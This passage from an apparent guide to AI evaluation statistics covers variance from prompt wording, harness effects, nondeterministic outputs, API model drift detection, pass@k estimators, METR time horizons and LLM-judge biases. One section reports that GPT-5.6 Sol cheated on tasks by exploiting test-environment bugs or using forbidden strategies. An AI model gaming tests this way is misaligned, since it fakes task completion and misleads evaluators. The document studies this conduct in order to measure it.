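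Messing also checked how well an ordinary standard error describes the uncertainty when an evaluator picks just one of the 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and judge (or tested model). The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the average over all combinations, or for MMLU over all combinations with the same model:

| Experiment | Shortfall of the ordinary standard error | Ordinary interval | Interval that includes set-up error |
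|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning, 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The ordinary intervals performed well on MMLU because prompt wording hardly affected two of the three models. The results for the other two experiments probably overstate the reliability of the ordinary interval. The interval allows for question noise, but every combination used the same items as the overall average, so that noise could not cause an interval to miss the average.

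Messing left the pairwise comparisons out of this check. One judge preferred response A in 5% to 15% of cases and another in 55% to 71%, so an average across the judges would not represent either one.

Some of this error shrinks as the test grows. Suppose an evaluator asks n items once in each of J set-ups. Write τ² for the variance between set-ups and I for the variance from particular items suiting particular set-ups. V and S are the question and answer variances, as before. Then:

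variance of the score = τ²/J + V/n + (I + S)/(n × J)

Adding items reduces every term except τ²/J. With a single set-up, the ordinary interval therefore narrows around a wrong value, as it did with the retailer's judge. In a simulation by Messing, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing adjusted the variances to make the effect easy to see, so the simulation is better evidence of the problem's direction than of its usual size.

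The formula treats the set-up as a *random factor*, meaning that the tested set-ups are a sample of those the evaluator could reasonably have used. Messing treats prompt wordings this way but treats the temperature, the judge and the scoring method as fixed choices, because there is no natural population to sample them from. For these, an evaluator can report how much the result changes from one choice to another.

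### Spreading a test over several set-ups

Sampling several set-ups need not cost more. Suppose the retailer hasn't settled on a prompt, different wordings shift the assistant's accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the accuracy is about 50%. The analyst can divide the 500 questions at random among several wordings instead of using one for all of them:

| Design | Calls | Actual standard error (points) |
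|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording | 500 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 items, one wording | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| 500 items, 100 for each of 5 wordings | 500 | 2.6 |
| 500 items, 50 for each of 10 wordings | 500 | 2.4 |

Using five wordings reduces the error more than increasing the number of questions tenfold. But the ordinary formula would give an error of 2.2 points for the design with five wordings and 0.7 for the one with more questions.

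For the five-wording design, the analyst can estimate the standard error by taking the average score for each wording and dividing the standard deviation of those five averages by √5. Because five averages give only a rough estimate of the spread, a 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The interval then extends about 7 points each way, which is wide but accounts for the choice of wording.

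Comparing two models on the same prompt wordings cancels any effect that a wording has on both equally. However, a wording can help one model and hurt another. In Messing's MMLU experiment, prompt effects that differed between models made up 1.5% of the variance, compared with 0.5% for effects common to all models. Using the same prompt for every model would therefore have left most of the prompt-related error in place, so a lead seen with one wording is worth checking with others.

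### Scores belong to a model and a harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, at $19,000.

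The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

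OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction switched on.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the purpose. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same conditions, so it is the natural choice for comparing models, although even a common harness may suit some models better than others. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will run Astra with the adapter's settings. An evaluator checking for dangerous capabilities should also look at the higher score, because a harness that discards the model's reasoning can hide an ability that other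 users will be able to use.

Comparisons are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. Astra is still far ahead, but a smaller lead could have disappeared or reversed.

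### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

Even with the prompt and harness fixed, the same request can produce different outputs. At temperature zero, a model always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. Calculating the scores involves adding many numbers, and computers round the intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101.

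The order of the additions can depend on how busy the provider is. To save time, a provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

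In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that the main cause of this variation is the changing batch size. A common explanation is that the chip's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the company rejects this as the main cause because the calculation normally contains no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first. Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

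Measurements fit the near-tie explanation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API, the outputs diverged rarely and at few token positions. A few different tokens can still change many final answers when a model reasons at length. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues' finding that technical differences of this kind shifted results by up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

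The effect of the batch averages out like answer noise, because the batch changes from call to call. But *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that Yuan and colleagues also found effects from chip type, chip count and numerical format. If the hardware and format stay the same throughout a test, repeating it will not reveal their effect.

### What happened when researchers replayed identical requests

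In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to study whether a language model can predict from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. They first had to show that the model gave stable readings, using pass marks fixed in advance. The model failed both main checks, so the planned study never began.

In the first check, the model read parts of four solutions to each arithmetic problem and gave each solution a probability of being correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these probabilities, then repeated the measurement in the same session. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), but the result was 0.400.

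The probabilities themselves had hardly changed, with a median shift of 0.007 against an allowed 0.03. But there was almost nothing to rank, because in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and the closest two probabilities typically differed by less than a billionth. More sampling would not have helped, since a design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 of Zhu and Zhang's simulations. They accept that their choice of problems caused this, so the 0.400 is weak evidence about how stable endpoints are in general.

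The second check is more informative about endpoints. Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten solutions in each of 100 requests, then sent the identical requests again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, when 99 were required. The information the provider returned with the answers had not changed.

The test was very strict because a single swap anywhere in the ranking of ten solutions counted as a mismatch. The judge picked the same best solution in 95 of the 100 requests and kept 98.6% of all pairs of solutions in the same order.

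When Zhu and Zhang replayed the requests several times a day in a follow-up experiment, 80.5% of the rankings typically matched within a day and 80.0% between days. This showed that the delay did not cause the changes they had first called "overnight drift". Five further days gave almost the same result. Typical same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across endpoints from four providers (DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen).

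The study logged 52,988 request attempts in the original campaigns, but the two failed checks rest on only 31 sets of solutions and 100 replayed requests. All the rankings were of solutions to arithmetic problems, and the percentages would be different for other tasks. The general finding, that evaluators can't count on exact repetition from a shared endpoint, is fairly convincing because it held at four providers. In a test that averages hundreds of right-or-wrong grades, this kind of instability would mostly be another source of answer noise.

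Evaluators who need stable rankings can combine several rankings of the same request. In a simulation based on the measured instability, combining five per request raised exact agreement to 98%. Evaluators can also run an open model on their own hardware with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one serving program that offers them. Zhu and Zhang tried such kernels in a different program, and 98.7% of valid rankings matched when the server was quiet. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%. Load can therefore cause as much instability as Zhu and Zhang saw on the commercial endpoints, but they do not claim that it did.

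### Detecting a changed model

Providers can also replace or modify a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

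A dated model name is safer than a general one, but behaviour can still differ slightly when the weights are fixed, according to Anthropic documentation cited by Zhu and Zhang. The fingerprint that some providers return to identify their system did not reliably show whether rankings would match. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and rankings with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than rankings with different ones. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings failed to match even though its fingerprint never changed.

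A better check is to compare the outputs themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from commercial endpoints for four of Meta's open Llama models and compared them with answers from the weights that Meta had released. Their test uses a measure of similarity, k, between two texts. For a set of answers A from the endpoint and a set B from the reference model, it calculates the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*:

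MMD² = (average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result should be close to zero. An analyst can see how far from zero it could get by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the result each time.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of modifications, so it can miss a real change. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of the 31 endpoints had a different output distribution from Meta's weights.

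A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes this harder because it needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. It ranks that answer among several from the reference model. If the endpoint serves the genuine model, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

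An evaluator can't check a closed model against public weights, but can save its outputs and compare them with later ones. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features in the text. For grey-box access, where the endpoint returns token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes monitoring the probabilities for a single output token after a short fixed prompt. Most modifications to a model affect nearly all its weights, so they may be detectable from even one token.

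A positive result shows that the outputs changed, but the score may not have. For example, a provider might add a watermark that alters word choice without affecting accuracy. The evaluator still has to rerun the items that matter for the conclusion.

Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then testing models with changes of known strength. His experiments also show that settings matter. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested only two small open models and caused the changes himself, but an evaluator who checks a model only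 with reasoning on could miss this kind of change.

### Comparing systems over time

Suppose the retailer tests assistant A on Monday and assistant B on Tuesday, and on Monday night the provider that hosts both switches to a lower-precision numerical format that reduces accuracy by 3 points. B will look 3 points worse than it should. If the analyst instead sends each question to both assistants within a few minutes, in random order, the switch affects both about equally and its effect mostly cancels. This interleaving also protects the comparison against changes in load and missing responses when the service is busy.

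A provider may change only one of the two models being compared. To detect this, the analyst can set aside a fixed group of control questions and send them to both models several times a day. The repeats within a day show how much the answers vary when the model is probably unchanged. Without those repeats, an analyst who saw 78 of 100 rankings match the next day might conclude, as Zhu and Zhang first did, that something had changed overnight.

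One day of repeats may not be enough for this baseline. In Zhu and Zhang's five-day follow-up, typical agreement within a day ranged from 78% to 82.5%, and nothing they recorded in advance distinguished the worst day from the others. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the testing occasion as a separate source of variance, like the items or the graders. Spreading the questions over several days makes the result less dependent on any one day, just as using several prompt wordings makes it less dependent on any one wording.

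## How attempts and compute per task change a capability score

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, it will probably fail if it gets only one attempt but succeed at least once if it gets five. The result also depends on how long each attempt may run, because an agent that hits a spending limit might have been a few steps from finishing. A capability score therefore has a definite meaning only when the evaluator fixes the number of attempts and the tokens, money and time allowed for each one.

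### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

Let x be a model's success rate on one item, as before. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − x)^k. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − x)^k

chance of success in all k attempts = x^k

The evaluator doesn't know x, so a shortcut is to use the observed success rate. For 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

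This shortcut is biased downward. The chance of at least one success rises steeply when x is low and then levels off, so an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. If x is 0.3, the correct answer is 0.832, but the shortcut would average only 0.760 over many repetitions of the ten-attempt study.

Counting groups of attempts avoids the bias. Here, let n be the number of attempts at one item and c the number that succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is:

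1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Ten attempts contain 252 different groups of five. If three of the attempts succeed, 21 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Each group is a fair sample of five attempts, so it contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − x)^5. The average over all 252 groups has the same expected value, even though the groups overlap. The same argument gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of success in all k attempts:

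C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of the probability that two attempts both succeed (k = 2) is 3/45, or 0.067. The shortcut of squaring the success rate gives 0.3² = 0.09 and is too high on average. For k = 5, the unbiased estimate is zero because only three attempts succeeded.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one study. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one success in five attempts ranges from 29% to over 99%.

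Success in at least one attempt is the relevant measure when failures have minor consequences and someone can recognise a success. This is true for a mathematician with a proof checker and for an attacker whose failed attempts don't alert the target. It isn't true for the retailer's customer, who can't tell which of five different answers about her kettle is right. A retailer that wants every customer with the same question to get a correct answer should measure how often all k attempts succeed.

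### Why an average success rate is not enough

The average success rate over a set of tasks doesn't determine how much repeated attempts will help:

| Success rates on the tasks | One attempt | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the others | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 91% | 9% |
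| 100% on a third, 50% on a third, 0% on a third | 50% | 67% | 33% |

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any given try, all the variation is answer noise, and ten tries at a task almost always produce a success. If it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, all the variation is question noise, and more tries don't raise the score. The evaluator therefore has to apply the estimators to each task separately and then average the results.

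Real results can be close to the last row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Ten tries would probably solve about two-thirds of the tasks, well below the 99.9% expected if its overall success rate of about half applied to every task. The figure could be somewhat higher than two-thirds, since METR runs each task only a handful of times and GPT-5 may have had a small chance on some tasks it never solved.

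### A fixed budget for each problem

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The conjectures come from the tradition of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing hard problems. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 of spending and 72 hours of work.

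A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. A lead of 2 to 0 would be weak evidence by itself, but counting later experiments, Astra solved those two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, so its success there was not luck.

A pricing mistake showed that the score depends directly on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. During the same run, it disproved a third conjecture for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom did not count. A $500 limit would have included it, giving a score of 3 out of 68. Their correction is imperfect because the budget display showed about $140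 left when Astra had already spent $300, and Astra might have paced its work differently with accurate figures.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
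| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI keeps 3% as the official score because the extra attempts had no common budget and were spread unevenly across problems.

Longer attempts seem to have mattered more than additional ones. Every solution Astra found to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the original limit. Further attempts might still produce a cheaper solution, since the cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold.

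Based on the individual costs, a limit of $200 per attempt would have reduced Astra's record to 4 of 6 on problem 74 and 2 of 4 on problem 126. A $100 limit would have reduced it to 2 of 6 and 0 of 4. These figures assume that Astra would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

Astra solved none of the other 63 conjectures. It made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of them, for a total of 172 attempts. The results therefore look more like a mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks than a set of tasks that each have a small chance of being solved. But a few failures on one problem can't rule out a moderate chance of solving it. With a success rate of 20%, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

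By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those solutions show that the problems were solvable, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark partly to provide that information. Their 3% success rate is for one model, in one harness, with one attempt and $300 per problem.

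### Comparing people and models at different budgets

METR has measured how results change with spending on a task with no pass mark. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training further. The money had to cover the models' own running costs and the computing for their experiments.

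METR estimated the human effort by interviewing two leading contributors and by having a model assess the work behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls this figure very uncertain.

METR defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people spending $10,000 at the estimated rate would achieve about 4%. The best model could therefore be ahead of people in a test that stopped at $1,000 but would be behind in one that continued to $10,000.

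### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's better-known measure, the 50% time horizon, compares models with people by task difficulty instead of money. METR calculates it from 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would give two hours. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates by people who know the work. When METR (2026) announced the current suite, it reported measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

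The model then attempts each task several times, within limits on tokens and time. METR grades every run as pass or fail and checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the logistic formula, which can be rewritten as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t. Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the predicted success rate is 70% on three-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less.

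Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits a new curve to each resampled data set, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

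A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

### Why the longest horizons are unstable

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Once a model solves many of the hardest tasks, few failures remain to show where the curve should cross 50%. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

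Under this formula, a small difference in success rate can produce a large difference in the time horizon. With β fixed at 0.6, a 60% success rate on eight-hour tasks implies a horizon of 16 hours, while a 70% success rate implies 33 hours. With 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the difference between those rates is about three tasks.

Failures on very easy tasks can also inflate the estimated time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on short tasks, so a few unexpected ones make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

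A modelling mistake had a similar effect until METR corrected it in March 2026. The fitting procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

Other defensible choices change the estimates more than that correction does. METR tried several other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and most of these alternative estimates fall within its wide intervals.

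Errors in the human times are harder to assess because METR's intervals don't account for them. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since a task can rank among the longest partly because of error. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

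*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

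Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, equal ratios of task length would not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

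### Why GPT-5.6 Sol received three different horizons

METR had few long tasks for precisely estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, and the model cheated on some of them. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness.

METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Counting them as failures lowers the curve at long task lengths. Counting them as successes removes so many failures that the curve crosses 50% at no less than nine times the length of the longest task, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data,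 which makes the 71-hour estimate extremely uncertain.

The three rules also measure different things. A user who needs the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. But a cheating attempt doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the task honestly, so the resulting 11.3 hours may be too low for someone assessing dangerous capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts would be reasonable if Sol cheated at random, but if it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts would make it look more capable than it is. Counting cheating as success partly measures how easy the test programs are to exploit.

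METR believes that prompts and task instructions also affect how often models cheat. A differently worded warning might therefore change Sol's horizon under the standard rule, even if its ability to do the work stayed the same.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

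*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, so METR could only have estimated such a horizon there by extrapolating.

The update also included tasks that require more judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at coding tasks with an automatic check may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model chooses what to investigate, even when it has plenty of attempts and money.

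## How language-model judges make mistakes

The analyst sends a judge the reply that wrongly gives the kettle customer 60 days instead of 30, along with the customer's question and grading instructions. The judge writes a verdict, and a short program extracts the score. The score may be wrong because the instructions are vague, the judge doesn't know the shop's policy or is swayed by the reply's style, or the program misreads the verdict.

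### What the judge receives

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. A judge can grade a single answer or choose the better of two, and the evaluator can add a correct reference answer. Comparing pairs reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single grades avoid this growth, but they are more likely to shift when the judge model changes.

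Clear instructions help a lot. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models grade answers from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer and a rubric, which listed what to assess and described each score. The table shows how well the average of five grades correlated with human grades:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
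| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five. When the prompt included both the rubric and the reference answer, asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before the grade made almost no difference.

Errors in extracting a judge's verdict can be rare if the answer format is strict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges for one-word verdicts, and fewer than 0.1% of the verdicts were unreadable. But 21 of the 28 unreadable verdicts came from one model, so it is worth checking where such failures come from before dropping them.

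### What repeated judgments can fix

A judge may give the same reply a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Write b for its bias on this reply and s² for the variance of its scores between runs. If the analyst averages R independent judgments:

mean squared error = b² + s²/R

Averaging more judgments reduces only the random part of the judge's error. If the 60-day reply deserves a 1 and the judge gives it sometimes a 4 and sometimes a 5, the average will settle at about 4.5.

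Removing the random part of a judge's error is still worthwhile. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's grades correlated with human grades at 0.635 when it gave one deterministic grade and at 0.666 when five sampled grades were averaged. Taking the most common of the five grades gave only 0.647, probably because an average can fall between whole grades, such as 4.5.

However, a judge's grades may be consistent but wrong. When GPT-4o graded without the rubric, its grades matched human grades less well, but its repeated grades agreed with each other as well as they had with the rubric (0.909 without it and 0.908 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

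For right-or-wrong verdicts, the benefit of a majority vote depends on how the judge's errors are spread across answers. The retailer's judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If it has a 30% chance of accepting any wrong answer each time it judges one, a majority of five judgments lowers the false-positive rate to 16%. If it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, voting changes nothing. If it accepts the 60-day reply 70% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time.

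In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. They ran each judge five times on the same answers to measure random variation, then reworded and reformatted the answers to see how far the scores moved. Formatting effects were generally large and differed considerably between judges. To limit them, the researchers pull scores towards the middle and add random noise, so that a formatting effect of the measured size will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen limit. This discourages people from reading too much into small differences, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

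### Order, length and formatting

MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, helped make language-model judges popular in 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%, mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. They also padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 2 cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21.

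Tests like these have to separate bias, where a judge changes its verdict because of something irrelevant to quality, from ordinary mistakes such as overlooking a factual error. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench around this distinction in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For most of the 12 biases tested, a language model rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as length to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. For the other biases, the researchers changed the order of the answers, the surrounding text or the writer's stated identity.

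They measured how often a correct verdict became wrong after the change. Their 18 judges included general models and models trained specifically for judging, such as Prometheus:

| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Length | Attractive formatting | Order | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 11% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 84% | 31% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 | 80% | 13% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
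| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 41% | 22% | 46% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 66% | 41% | 53% | 35% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 51% | 53% | 31% | 42% |

For the best judges, these rates probably exaggerate the harm. The changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong but also 291 of its wrong verdicts correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 points, and some of the flips may have come from inconsistency or side effects of the rewriting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong verdicts became correct, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

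High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee low bias. Two of the specialised judges were 83% accurate before the changes, but one changed a correct verdict 23% of the time and the other 11%.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had language models compare answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple format for headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

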